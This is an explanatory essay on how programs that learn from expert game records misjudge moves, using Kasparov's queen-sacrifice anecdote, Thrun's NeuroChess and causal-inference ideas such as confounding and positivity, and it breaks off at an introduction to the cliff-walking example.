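# Unstated human reasons in training data: the chess queen sacrifice and the limits of learning from experts

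## Two chess programs that misread grandmaster games

Many computer programs learn a skill from records of experts. A chess program can learn from grandmasters' published games, a driving program from recorded steering, and a medical program from hospital files. These records show what the expert did and often how it turned out, but they seldom include the expert's reason, which is often what made the action succeed. A program trained only on actions and results may therefore learn that an action leads to success when the success depended on something nobody wrote down.

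The best-known example comes from *Deep Thinking* (2017), by the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov. In the early 1980s, according to Kasparov, the British computer scientist Donald Michie and some colleagues fed a program positions from grandmaster games. When the program played, it attacked and immediately gave up its queen for almost nothing. The usual explanation is that a grandmaster who gives up a queen has nearly always worked out that doing so wins. Queen sacrifices and victories therefore go together in grandmaster games, and the program treated the sacrifice as the cause of the victory. Brian Christian retells the story in *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a popular history of attempts to make AI systems do what people want.

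Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote out a chess program on paper in 1948, before any machine could run it. As Friedel recounts in *Frederic's chess tales*, they assigned 1 point to a pawn, 3 to a knight, 3½ to a bishop, 5 to a rook and 10 to the queen, the strongest piece. A player who trades a queen for a pawn is nine points down on that scale and normally loses against a competent opponent.

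A sacrifice is a deliberate loss of material for something the standard piece values leave out, such as an unstoppable attack on the other king. Whether it works depends on exact details of the position, so the player has to calculate. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, in 1977 Michie printed two positions that were identical except for one pawn, to show why a chess program needs search, that is, looking ahead through moves and replies. Strong players also miscalculate sometimes. A chess column in the Deccan Herald describes a game between Nikolai Borge and Sune Berg Hansen in which Borge could have retreated his queen but chose to sacrifice it, and never got back into the game. So queen sacrifices tend to go with wins in good players' games, but there are exceptions.

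### Learning the move and learning the result

There are two quite different things a program can learn from a grandmaster's game, and retellings of the queen story tend to blur them.

A chess program can learn which move a grandmaster plays. It then has a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Imitation learning means learning a policy from an expert's recorded decisions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the program learns to predict the expert's action from the recorded situation, then takes the action it predicts on its own turn.

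A program can instead learn which positions win. This is outcome prediction, learning from records how situations or actions turned out. It produces a value function, which estimates how well things will turn out from a situation, given who acts from then on. To choose a move, the program compares the positions it could move to and picks the one with the highest estimate.

In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021), Christian described two networks in the Go program AlphaGo. The value network estimates how likely the player is to win from a given board. The policy network picks out moves that look promising, and AlphaGo's makers trained it to predict which move a human had played from a given board.

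The two kinds of learner go wrong in different ways. GPT-2, a 2019 language model that predicts text, is an almost pure example of the first kind. Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) describes a game between GPT-2 and the blogger, who plays chess very occasionally. GPT-2 handles moves as short strings of letters and digits and has no representation of winning. It played about evenly for much of the game, then lost its queen for no reason and eventually lost. It played as a poor copier would, and nothing in the game suggests a preference for sacrifices.

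Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection of grandmaster games contains 10,000 positions in which the player could give up the queen for a pawn. Grandmasters do it in 10 of them and win 9 of those games. In the other 9,990 positions they play something else and win 40 per cent of the time. A program that clones behaviour learns that grandmasters make the sacrifice once in a thousand such positions, so it hardly ever plays it. A program that learns from outcomes finds that the sacrifice wins 90 per cent of the time and other moves win 40 per cent. If nothing else in its inputs distinguishes the 10 positions from the rest, it rates the sacrifice as the better move in all 10,000.

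The queen story therefore makes sense as a story about outcome prediction. Grandmasters keep their queens nearly all the time, so a program that faithfully copied their moves would do the same. It is wrong to say that the program threw away its queen because it imitated grandmasters, even though it did learn from them.

### What stands behind the queen story

The story rests on a retelling that Kasparov published some thirty-five years after the supposed experiment, and no report of the experiment by Michie's group has been found. Details vary between versions. In some, the program learns from positions, and in others it learns from hundreds of thousands of whole games. This difference matters because a program could not have learned that sacrifices win from positions with no results attached.

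Kasparov has also given a different account of why such programs failed. In *There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine* (2017), published the same year as the book, he says that people tried learning from examples on chess machines in the 1980s but had too little data and could not sift it fast enough. He argues that a method that is worthless with a few thousand examples can become powerful with billions. That may well be true of translation, his main example, but more data would not have helped the program in the story. If grandmasters sacrifice queens when it works, a hundred times as many of their games will show the same association between sacrifices and wins, only measured more precisely.

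Michie was in a position to do an experiment of this kind. He had worked at Bletchley Park during the war and held the chair of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh from 1967 to 1985, according to the biographical note in his *On Machine Intelligence* (1986). But the work on machine learning in chess that he published in those years looks rather different. Michie (1982) compared three ways for a computer to perform a difficult classification of chess positions. Looking ahead through the moves took 7.67 milliseconds and about 2,100 words of memory. Looking up the answer in a stored table took 1.12 milliseconds and 67,700 words. A decision tree, a branching series of questions that a learning program had built automatically, took 0.96 milliseconds and 2,500 words.

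Michie and Hayes-Michie's *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988), a report to the US Army, explains where trees like this come from. The learning program, typically Ross Quinlan's ID3, takes positive and negative examples, each described by the same attributes, and builds a tree that separates them. For chess, the group worked on endgames, when few pieces remain. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist, had computed some of these endgames completely, so his database showed with certainty whether a position was won and which move was best. A program learning from that database doesn't need to judge a move by who won the game, so the error in the queen story could hardly arise there.

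In the same report, Michie and Hayes-Michie argued that the more complex a mental skill is, the more of it the expert holds in intuitive form and cannot state. They therefore thought that designers of expert systems (programs meant to give advice as a specialist would) were mostly wrong to hope they could interview experts and write down their rules. They also gave a small example of the difficulty. They had sent thirteen grandmasters the longest winning line in the ending of king and two bishops against king and queen, and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to use their comments publicly. They attributed the poor response to awe at the complexity of the problem, though ordinary reluctance to look foolish would also explain it.

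Their solution was to have the machine learn from examples, as an apprentice does, but they had in mind examples that a teacher had graded and put in order. Grandmasters play to beat each other, and nobody added to the collection of their games the ones a learner would most need to see, in which a player tries the same queen sacrifice one move too early and loses.

None of this is evidence against the experiment having happened, because research groups leave many experiments unpublished, and a program that lost in a few moves could easily be one of them. But it does limit what the story can support. Even if a program from the early 1980s did give up its queen, it might have rated sacrifices highly because they accompany wins, or it might have failed to detect that the opponent could take the queen, as GPT-2 presumably did. Telling these explanations apart would require the scores the program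 gave the positions before and after the move, which the retellings don't include.

### How NeuroChess learned from results

A case with a published record came about ten years later, with a program called NeuroChess. Sebastian Thrun, then a doctoral researcher in machine learning, described it in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess*, a paper in the proceedings of the 1994 NIPS conference.

Most chess programs of the time combined a search, which looks ahead through possible moves, with a hand-written evaluation function, which scores the boards the search reaches. Thrun used the search from GNU-Chess, a freely available program that researchers used as a benchmark, and replaced its evaluation function with a neural network that learned to score boards from the final results of games. This network, which he calls V, is a value function in the sense above. It takes 175 numbers describing the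 board, which are hand-made features supplied by the computer-chess expert Hans Berliner, and outputs a single score.

A game's result comes only at the end, but the program needs scores for positions in the middle. Thrun used temporal difference learning, which works backwards from the result to score earlier positions. In the interview with Wiblin, Christian illustrates this with a weather forecast. If a forecaster gives Friday an 80 per cent chance of rain on Monday, and 60 per cent on Tuesday, they can correct Monday's estimate without waiting for Friday, because the later estimate is probably better.

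In NeuroChess the last board of a game gets the target value 1 if White won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black won. Every earlier board gets its target from the network's own score for the board two half-moves later (a half-move is one player's turn):

$$V_{\text{target}}(s_t) = \gamma \cdot V(s_{t+2})$$

Here $s_t$ is the board at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which Thrun set at 0.98. Each pass over the games carries information about the result a little further back towards the opening, and the discount weakens it at each step. In a win that lasts 67 moves, the board after White's third move lies 64 steps before the end, so even a network that fitted every target exactly would value it at $0.98^{64}$, or about 0.27. When Thrun left the discount out, learning failed completely. A network that scores every board as 0 satisfies the rule everywhere except at the end of a game. To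 keep his network from settling on this solution, Thrun made it learn twenty times faster from final boards than from others.

One could train V entirely by self-play, in which a program produces its own games and learns from their results. Gerald Tesauro had reached grandmaster-level backgammon with temporal difference learning, and others had tried to repeat this in chess and Go with less success. Thrun objected to relying on self-play alone because most chess boards are not interesting. If one side is a queen and a rook ahead, the result is hardly in doubt, and a program learns little from such boards. Grandmaster games contain balanced, sensible positions, so NeuroChess started each training game with a random number of moves from one and then played against itself to the end. Thrun found this mixture very important for learning a good evaluation in reasonable time.

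The program also learned from grandmasters in a second way. Before training V, Thrun trained another network, the chess model M, on 120,000 expert games. M takes the 175 features of a board and predicts their values two half-moves later.

His example of what M is good for is the knight fork, in which an enemy knight attacks king and queen together. The king has to move, and the queen falls. A network that learns only by noticing correlations needs to see a good many forks before it works out that the position of the queen relative to the knight matters and the number of weak pawns does not. M shortens this. It can indicate how much a small change in each feature now would alter the features two half-moves on. V already has some opinion about how much those later features are worth. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of how much each feature matters now:

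$$\frac{\partial V_{\text{target}}(s_t)}{\partial s_t} \approx \gamma \cdot \frac{\partial V(s_{t+2})}{\partial s_{t+2}} \cdot \frac{\partial M(s_t)}{\partial s_t}$$

The training procedure then fits V to these slopes as well as to the target values, just as a curve is easier to draw through three points if you also know its slope at each one. Thrun calls the method explanation-based neural network learning because M in effect explains why a board was good or bad. The explanation is based on what usually happens next in expert games, and neither M nor V has access to the experts' own reasons for their moves.

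### The queen in the centre

Thrun prints one complete game, with NeuroChess playing White against GNU-Chess, and says he chose it because it shows strengths and shortcomings. About 90 per cent of the boards used to train that version of NeuroChess came from expert play.

NeuroChess opened by moving its king's pawn one square. On move two it brought its queen out to f3, where a black knight attacked it, and on move three it moved the queen to d5, in the center. Beginner's books advise against bringing the queen out this early, because the opponent can develop pieces by attacking it, forcing it to keep moving. Two moves later, a black pawn could have captured the queen on d5 if the pawn had not been shielding its own king from a white bishop. A second knight then came out and drove the queen to d4.

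Thrun explains this behaviour in a footnote. When a grandmaster moves the queen to the centre, the queen is usually safe there, and a central queen correlates with winning in the database. NeuroChess scored a central queen as good based on this correlation alone. Thrun adds that the effect disappears with a larger share of self-play, but training then takes drastically longer.

Thrun's four-sentence footnote is the best evidence there is for an error of this kind in an early chess program, but it is thinner than I would like. Thrun could check the correlation in the database, and he states it as a fact. The printed moves show the behaviour. His evidence that the expert games caused it is that the habit went away when self-play increased, but he gives no figures for how often the program moved its queen early or how much self-play it took to end the habit. I see no particular reason to doubt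 him, though he could easily have printed a measurement.

The same paper offers a rival explanation for at least part of what went wrong. Thrun calls the program's openings incredibly poor in general and says this is no surprise, because temporal difference learning carries values from the end of the game towards the beginning, and little of the information is left by move three. That would explain aimless openings, but it explains less well why the program moves its queen towards one particular kind of square. The footnote's explanation seems better for that behavior.

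The network's design probably made things worse. The version in the printed game had no hidden units, the intermediate elements that let a neural network treat a combination of features differently from each feature alone. Without them, V amounts to a weighted sum in which each feature has its own fixed weight. Such a network cannot represent "a central queen is good if nothing can harass it" unless one of Berliner's 175 features already expresses that combination. Otherwise it can only give a central queen a positive or negative weight, and the grandmasters' games favour a positive one. Thrun does not make this connection, but in his discussion he does complain that the features leave out part of the board and that neural networks cannot assign arbitrary values to every combination of features.

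Jay Scott, who had seen half a chapter of Thrun's thesis before it appeared, reports a result that the paper leaves out (*NeuroChess*, 2000). Learning from self-play alone failed, learning mainly from expert games left artifacts like the wandering queen, and a mixture worked best. The footnote's remedy, self-play, therefore helped only up to a point, and it was also slow. A grandmaster's move was already in the database, but for each move of its own NeuroChess had to look ahead and score a large number of boards, and its neural network took about a hundred times as long to score each one as a good hand-written evaluation. Thrun's experiments already ran for between two days and two weeks, on up to 20 workstations.

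### How well it played

NeuroChess won the printed game despite its queen excursion. It was a pawn ahead by move 12, chased Black's queen for about eight moves, promoted a pawn to a queen on move 63 and gave checkmate on move 67. Thrun concludes from this and other games that the program had learned to protect and trade material and to guard its king. It often played endgames poorly, even when it was ahead. Scott was struck by the sharp contrast between strong moves and absurd ones, and suspected that the design lacked something that longer training would not supply.

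Thrun also reports longer series of games against GNU-Chess, with and without the chess model M. Each series had as many test games as training games. NeuroChess always searched to depth 2, where depth is the number of half-moves a program looks ahead.

| Games | Wins without M, GNU-Chess at depth 2 | Wins with M, GNU-Chess at depth 2 | Wins without M, GNU-Chess at depth 4 | Wins with M, GNU-Chess at depth 4 |
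|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 73 | 85 | 2 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 190 | 215 | 3 | 8 |
| 2,400 | 239 | 316 | 3 | 11 |

When both programs searched to the same depth, NeuroChess beat GNU-Chess in 316 of 2,400 games (about 13 per cent) with its chess model, M, and in 239 (about 10 per cent) without it. The model hurt its results at first but helped later. When GNU-Chess looked two half-moves further ahead, NeuroChess won almost no games with or without the model. NeuroChess was still improving when the experiments ended, and Thrun told Scott by e-mail that he thought more work and training would improve it significantly.

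The table compares learning with M to learning without M, and does not measure how the share of expert games affected results. The network it tested also had 80 hidden units, while the one in the printed game had none. The published figures don't show how many games, if any, NeuroChess lost because of its habit of centralising the queen.

### A sacrifice and a placement

NeuroChess is not the program in Kasparov's story, though people sometimes treat it as the documented version. Both programs learned from grandmasters that a certain way of using the queen goes with winning, then used it that way without the conditions under which grandmasters do. The program in Kasparov's story gave its queen away, and the only evidence for this is an anecdote told by someone who did not do the experiment. NeuroChess put its queen on a bad square but kept it, and its developer published the moves, the settings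 and his own diagnosis.

The two acts also differ in how much damage they do. Giving up a queen for nothing loses the game almost at once, so a program that did this regularly would be useless and its makers would soon notice. Bringing the queen out too early loses a few moves, which a weak opponent may never exploit, so a program can have this flaw and still win a fair number of its games.

NeuroChess was also fairly well protected against the cruder error. Thrun trained V only on quiet boards, those with no exchange of pieces under way, because evaluation functions tend to misjudge a board in the middle of an exchange. In the printed game, the search looked three half-moves ahead and could extend to eleven where pieces were under threat. If the program considered simply giving up its queen for a pawn, the search would normally have reached the loss of the queen before V evaluated the board.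 So Thrun's paper cannot confirm that a program of the early 1980s sacrificed its queen for the reason Kasparov gives, since a program built like NeuroChess would have been unlikely to make that mistake.

NeuroChess made one sacrifice in the printed game, giving up a knight "for no apparent reason", as Thrun puts it, on the way to its second queen. This isn't enough to show that the program gave up the piece because grandmasters win when they make sacrifices. Thrun doesn't explain the loss, and a program that looks so few moves ahead can lose a knight in many ways.

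## Why a move that accompanies wins need not cause them

According to both Kasparov's story and Thrun's footnote, the program went wrong by mistaking a use of the queen that accompanied wins for a cause of them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that distinguishes accompanying a win from causing one, and one can use it to calculate how much confusing the two could hurt a program's performance.

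The observed probability, P(win | act), is the ordinary conditional probability: the chance of winning among cases in which people chose the act. Anyone with the records can calculate it. The forced probability, P(win | do(act)), is the chance of winning if somebody imposed the act regardless of the case. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains "do" as enforcing a treatment uniformly over a whole population. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, illustrate the difference with ice-cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because both increase in hot weather. Shutting every ice-cream shop would cut sales but leave crime unchanged.

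In grandmasters' games, the observed probability of winning after a queen sacrifice depends on when the grandmasters chose to sacrifice. A program weighing a sacrifice in its current position can't assume that anybody has chosen the moment, so that probability is the wrong one for it to use.

### Ten thousand invented positions

The numbers below are invented, like the earlier ones about grandmasters who give up a queen for a pawn, but these also cover whether the sacrifice works.

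Suppose a player could give up the queen in 10,000 positions. In 200 of them the sacrifice is sound, meaning that it wins whatever the opponent replies. In the other 9,800 it is unsound. Experts sacrifice in 180 of the 200 and, by mistake, in 10 of the rest. A sound sacrifice wins 95 per cent of the time, since even an expert occasionally spoils the follow-up, and an unsound one wins 5 per cent. Keeping the queen wins 70 per cent of the time in the 200 positions and 50 per cent elsewhere.

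| What experts do | 200 sound positions | 9,800 unsound positions | All 10,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice the queen | 180 games, 171 wins | 10 games, 0.5 wins | 190 games, 171.5 wins (90.3%) |
| Keep the queen | 20 games, 14 wins | 9,790 games, 4,895 wins | 9,810 games, 4,909 wins (50.0%) |

The half win is the average number of wins in ten games, each with a 5 per cent chance of winning. A program trained only on the right-hand column learns that sacrificing the queen wins 90 per cent of games and keeping it wins 50 per cent.

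Now suppose a rule forced players to sacrifice in all 10,000 positions. They would win 190 of the 200 games in which it is sound and 490 of the other 9,800:

$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.068$$

If a rule forced players to sacrifice the queen, they would win 6.8 per cent of their games, compared with 50.4 per cent if it forced them to keep her. The sacrifice looks 40 percentage points better than keeping the queen but is about 44 points worse.

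The 90.3 and the 6.8 are both averages of the same two win rates, 95 and 5 per cent, and they differ only in how much each rate counts. Of the sacrifices that experts made, 180 out of 190 were sound, so the 95 per cent dominates. Of all the positions, only 2 per cent are sound, so the 5 per cent dominates. Writing $s$ for whether a sacrifice is sound in the position, the observed probability is

$$P(\text{win} \mid \text{sacrifice}) = \sum_s P(\text{win} \mid \text{sacrifice}, s)\, P(s \mid \text{sacrifice})$$

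and the forced probability is

$$P(\text{win} \mid do(\text{sacrifice})) = \sum_s P(\text{win} \mid \text{sacrifice}, s)\, P(s)$$

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell call the second line the adjustment formula and derive it from two quantities that stay the same when someone imposes an act. In chess, forcing the sacrifice changes neither how many positions are sound nor how often a sacrifice wins in a given kind of position. It only stops the kind of position from affecting the decision to sacrifice.

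In one worked example, half of 700 patients take a drug. Among men, 93 per cent of those who take it recover, compared with 87 per cent of those who don't. Among women, the figures are 73 and 69 per cent. The drug helps both sexes, but three quarters of the people who took it were women, who recovered less often than men with or without it, so the pooled recovery rate is about 78 per cent with the drug and 83 per cent without. The adjustment formula corrects for this, giving recovery rates of 83.2 per cent with the drug and 78.2 per cent without.

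### What counts as a confounder

Soundness is a confounder in the chess example because it influences both the decision to sacrifice and the result of the game. A confounder can make a decision and a good result occur together even when the decision does not cause the result.

Statisticians long defined a confounder as something that precedes the decision and is associated with both the decision and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain that this definition fails because adjusting for some factors that fit it introduces bias instead of removing it. The paper instead defines confounding first. A decision is unconfounded, given certain recorded factors, if among cases alike in those factors the choice is unrelated to how the case would have turned out under either option. A confounder is then a member of a set of prior factors that makes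 the decision unconfounded but would no longer do so if any member were dropped. Soundness qualifies by itself, because in the example every sound position has the same chances, whichever way the expert decided.

The factors held equal in the comparison must be ones that the decision did not cause. Many queen sacrifices work by exposing the enemy king, and an exposed enemy king is associated with winning. If a program compared sacrifices only with other moves that had exposed the king equally, it would leave out the benefit it was meant to measure. The textbook illustrates the same point with a drug that acts by changing blood pressure and a study that measures blood pressure at the end.

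The right-hand column of the table doesn't show that a confounder is at work. Suppose that in a different game, giving up the queen wins 90 per cent of the time from any position, but experts seldom think of it. Their records would contain the same 190 and 9,810 games, with the same wins. Pearl holds that, in general, statistical methods can neither detect nor correct confounding without an assumption about what causes what. He adds that a larger sample doesn't make the answer any less sensitive to that assumption, which is why more games would not have helped the program in Kasparov's story.

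### The games that experts don't play

If someone labels each position as sound or unsound, a program can apply the adjustment formula and get 6.8 per cent, but its evidence about unsound sacrifices comes from ten games. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give another form of the formula that shows this dependence clearly, weighting each game in inverse proportion to how often experts choose the move in that kind of position. Experts take nine out of ten chances for a sound sacrifice, so each of those games counts as 1.1 positions. They make an unsound sacrifice in 10 of 9,800 positions, so each of those games counts as 980.

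The estimate therefore depends heavily on luck. There is a 60 per cent chance that all ten mistaken sacrifices lose, in which case the formula gives 1.9 per cent. If one wins, it gives 11.7 per cent, and if two win, 21.5 per cent. The conclusion that keeping the queen is better is much more reliable than the estimate, because at least five of the ten would have to win before the sacrifice looked better, and the odds against that are about 16,000 to one.

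Extra expert games do help here. A hundred times as many would contain about 1,000 mistaken sacrifices, enough to estimate their win rate to within about 1.5 percentage points.

Perfect experts would sacrifice in all 200 sound positions and nowhere else, so their records would contain no unsound sacrifices, and the formula requires the win rate of those games. Without it, the records could not rule out any result for forcing the sacrifice everywhere between winning 1.9 per cent of games, if every unsound sacrifice loses, and 99.9 per cent, if every one wins. This problem is a lack of support, where support means the situations and actions that occur in the data.

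Epidemiologists call the corresponding requirement positivity. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two ways data can fail to meet it. In their worked table, all 15 people with one combination of characteristics took the treatment. Such people may sometimes go untreated, in which case this sample missed them by chance and a larger one will eventually include some, or they may never go untreated, in which case no sample will include any. The table looks the same either way, so telling the two cases apart takes knowledge from outside the data.

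The ten mistaken sacrifices fall in between, as does a hospital example from Zivich and colleagues. Doctors give penicillin to a patient with a known allergy to it only by mistake. The probability is above zero, so a large enough collection of records would in principle include the outcomes, but Zivich and colleagues still class the gap as structural. Whether mistakes are frequent enough to learn from depends on the subject. In chess, better players make fewer bad sacrifices, so their games contain less evidence about what happens after one.

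The problem is worse with real positions than with two tidy categories. Positions rarely repeat outside the opening, so a program will almost never find the same one played both ways, however many games it has. It has to generalise from similar positions using a model, which fills the gaps with assumptions. Zivich and colleagues show that flexible machine learning doesn't remove this problem. They consider using a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate how likely each person in their table was to take the treatment. The method gives usable estimates if every final group in a tree must hold at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it can isolate the people who have no comparison group, and the calculation then divides by zero.

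A chess program that had learned only from perfect players would have seen no unsound queen sacrifices. In its records, players who are a queen down usually lose, but players who have just given up their queen usually win. The program might generalise from the first pattern and reject an unsound sacrifice, or from the second and play it.

More games by the same experts will not reduce the confounding, and they will improve the support only when the experts blunder. Better experts would make both problems worse. With perfect experts, the observed win rate after a sacrifice would rise from 90 to 95 per cent, and the data would contain no counterexamples.

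A gap in support matters less to a program that can recognise a sound sacrifice. Where the data cannot answer a question, Zivich and colleagues suggest asking about a plan that the data do cover. One such plan is to sacrifice when it is sound and keep the queen otherwise, which wins

$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.50 = 0.509$$

or 50.9 per cent of games. Perfect experts follow exactly this plan, so their results show directly what it is worth. A program that can follow it too never needs to know how badly an unsound sacrifice turns out.

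### Karpov's queen sacrifices

The example assumes that about 95 per cent of experts' queen sacrifices are sound. *Karpov's Queen Sacrifices and AI* (Maharaj and Polson, 2021) provides real figures for comparison. It uses the chess program Stockfish 14 to judge whether each of 16 queen sacrifices by Anatoly Karpov, the twelfth world champion, was the best move available.

According to the text, more than 90 per cent of the sacrifices were sound, but the table marks three of the 16 as inferior, which leaves 13, or 81 per cent. A footnote mentions a seventeenth sacrifice, against Judit Polgar, which was a blunder, and Karpov resigned at once. Including it lowers the share to 76 per cent.

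Stockfish rates Karpov's three inferior sacrifices 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1 points worse than the best moves. The paper calls these points centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, but its formula for converting scores into winning chances makes sense only if they are whole pawns. By that formula, a player who loses 2.1 pawns from a level position goes from a 50 per cent chance of winning to 23 per cent. On the usual scale, where a queen is worth nine pawns, giving one up for a single pawn is a net loss of eight, which reduces the chance to just under 1 per cent. So even in these three games, Karpov got substantial compensation for his queen. He was even more accurate when he sacrificed rooks and knights. Of the 16 such sacrifices the paper lists for comparison, 14 were the best move and the other two were each a tenth of a pawn worse.

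These results fit the idea that an expert gives up a queen very selectively, but they can't establish a rate for experts in general. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for 13 out of 16 runs from roughly 57 to 93 per cent. In four of the games, the players traded queens or the opponent also gave up a queen, so "sacrifice" is a loose description. A best move also need not force a win, since it may be the only way to save a draw. Karpov was also known for solid, low-risk play. According to the paper, Mikhail Tal, another world champion, was famous for unsound sacrifices. A study of his games would presumably have produced a lower figure.

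The paper also counts only sacrifices that Karpov made. Filling in the table of invented positions would require the sacrifices he considered and rejected, along with the good ones he missed. An engine could look for both in the positions of his other games.

### A reason that is on the board

Stockfish needed only the positions to judge Karpov's sacrifices, and this raises a difficulty for the diagnosis. In chess both players can see everything. Whether a sacrifice wins by force follows from the rules and the position, so a long enough search would settle it. It is odd to say that the grandmaster's reason was hidden from a program that had the complete position and failed to compute the reason from it.

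A doctor's file, unlike the record of a chess game, may lack the information behind a decision. If a doctor ordered a test because the patient looked unusually pale, and nobody wrote that down, no amount of computation on the file will recover that detail. In the chess program's case, somebody can add better features or a search and apply them to the same games.

There is a case for calling this problem poor representation instead of confounding. The program describes positions too coarsely, as NeuroChess did with its 175 features, so it lumps together positions that a grandmaster would never confuse. On this view, the data are fine and the solution is better engineering.

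But coarse features don't produce the error on their own. Suppose the same crude program learned from players who had tossed a coin in each of the 10,000 positions to decide whether to sacrifice. It still couldn't tell sound sacrifices from unsound ones, but because the players chose at random, it would find that sacrifices win about 7 per cent of games and keeping the queen wins about 50. It would learn always to keep the queen, and would win 50.4 per cent of the time. A program that recognises soundness wins 50.9 per cent. So in this example crude features alone lower the win rate by half a percentage point, and crude features combined with selective experts lower it by 44 points. Describing the error only as poor representation omits the experts' selectivity, without which nearly all of the loss disappears.

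VanderWeele and Shpitser use a definition of confounding that is always relative to some set of factors. The grandmaster's choice may therefore be nearly unconfounded given the whole position, but it is heavily confounded given only the coarse features. Many chess features are probably "surrogate confounders", their term for factors that reduce the bias without removing it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the program has a feature recording whether several pieces are aimed at the enemy king. They are in 1,000 of the 10,000 positions, including all 200 sound ones and 5 of the 10 in which experts sacrifice by mistake. Adjusting for this feature lowers the estimated probability of winning after a forced sacrifice from 90 per cent to about 14, compared with the true 6.8. But within the 1,000 positions, experts' sacrifices still win 93 per cent of the time, while forced ones would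 win only 23. The program would therefore sacrifice its queen in all 1,000 positions, including 800 in which it should not, and keep it in the rest. Adjusting for a feature can remove most of the bias on average but leave it nearly unchanged in the positions where the program will act on the estimate.

Statisticians who work with neural networks call this in-between case representation-induced confounding bias. *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) studies programs that compress a long patient record into a few numbers before estimating a treatment's effect. If the compression discards a confounder that was in the record, the estimate stays biased even with infinite data. Discarding information that affects only the decision, or neither the decision nor the outcome, does not cause this bias. *Towards Representation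 Learning for Weighting Problems in Design-Based Causal Inference* (2024) likewise treats confounding bias as a measure of what a representation loses from the full record, and so as a fault of the representation.

Melnychuk and colleagues tested the effect on artificial data with two recorded variables, both of which mattered. A simple neural network chose the wrong treatment in 9.8 per cent of cases when it kept two numbers per case, and in 30.8 per cent when it had to compress them into one. Confounding does not account for all of this increase, because compression also hides differences between individuals in how well the treatment works, much as the coin-tossing program misses the good sacrifices.

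Their remedy uses the full record, which still contains the information that compression discarded. It measures how much the chance of treatment varies among cases that the compressed version treats as identical, and from this calculates limits on the bias. If nobody had recorded the confounder, an analyst would have to guess that variation. The method withholds a decision wherever the treatment could be either better or worse within those limits. On the artificial data, this cut the one-number network's error rate by 12.9 points among the cases it still decided, though some of that gain may come from leaving out the hard cases.

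For the 10,000 invented positions, the odds of a sacrifice are about 1 to 52 overall and 9 to 1 in sound positions, a ratio of 465. With a ratio that large, their formula limits the forced probability only to between 1.9 and 99.8 per cent. A program that followed the method would at least not act on the 90 per cent it had observed, but it would still need a better description of the position to choose a move.

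The error in the estimate seems best described as "confounding". In chess, "poor representation" also seems right, because a programmer can correct the estimate with better features, without collecting new records. When nobody recorded the reason for a decision, only "confounding" applies, and better features don't help.

Even in chess, some of the reasons a move works are not visible on the board. Maharaj and Polson say that Tal sacrificed to drag opponents into complications that only one player would find a way out of. Such a sacrifice worked because of the opponent's limits and, often, the clock. Player strength is another such factor, because stronger players find more good sacrifices and also win more of their other games. Ratings and clock times would capture part of this if the records included them. A program that learned from Tal's results without that data could analyze every position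 perfectly and still overrate his sacrifices, because he won some of those games when his opponent missed the refutation.

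## Why the worth of a move depends on who plays on

A chess program that could tell sound queen sacrifices from unsound ones would avoid the confounding described above, but it could still lose games by playing the sound ones. A sound sacrifice wins only if the player then finds the right moves, and a player who misses one is usually just a queen down.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sacrifice wins if the player follows it with six exact moves and loses otherwise. An expert who finds each move with probability 0.99 wins $0.99^6$, or about 94 per cent, of these games. A learning program that finds each with probability 0.8 wins $0.8^6$, or about 26 per cent, but would win 50 per cent by keeping its queen. The program should therefore keep its queen, even though the expert is right to sacrifice in the same position against the same opponent.

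| Exact moves still to find | Expert wins | Learning program wins |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 26% |
| 5 | 95% | 33% |
| 4 | 96% | 41% |
| 3 | 97% | 51% |
| 2 | 98% | 64% |
| 1 | 99% | 80% |

The expert's chances hardly depend on how long the attack is, so a program that learns from experts' results will rate a six-move attack almost as highly as a one-move attack. But the program's own chances depend heavily on the length, so it should give up its queen only when the win takes three moves or fewer. The six-move sacrifice breaks even once the program finds each move about 89 per cent of the time.

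### The value of a position under a policy

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the standard definition of a value, which has the player built into it:

$$V^{\pi}_h(x) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'} \;\middle|\; x_h = x\right]$$

Here $x$ is the situation at step $h$, $H$ is the last step, and $r$ is the reward at each step. $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}$ is the average over everything that might happen if the policy $\pi$ makes every choice from step $h$ on. In chess, if the only reward is 1 for a win at the end, the value is the probability of winning. $Q^{\pi}(x, a)$ is the value when the next action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses all the later ones. In the six-move example, $Q$ for the sacrifice is 0.94 under the expert's policy and 0.26 under the program's.

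A program that learns from the results of experts' games estimates the value of a move under the experts' policy, because experts played the rest of every game in its data. Removing the confounding would not change this, because the forced probability, P(win | do(sacrifice)), fixes only the sacrifice and does not specify who plays the later moves. Even if experts had chosen their sound sacrifices by coin toss, they would have played on with their usual skill, and the six-move sacrifice would still have won 94 per cent of its recorded games.

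Expert values would do no harm if a program knew them exactly for every position. After the sacrifice, the correct move leads to a position with an expert value of 0.95 and every other move to one with a value of 0, so a program that compared them would find all six moves and win every time. But a program with partial knowledge can start attacks that it can't finish, because it may have learned from many games that a certain kind of sacrifice wins, while its estimates are too rough to pick out the one good move in the unusual position that follows.

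### Walking beside a cliff

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Two standard methods, SARSA and Q-learning, differ in whose future play they assume. Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task, a common teaching example, shows the effect of this difference.

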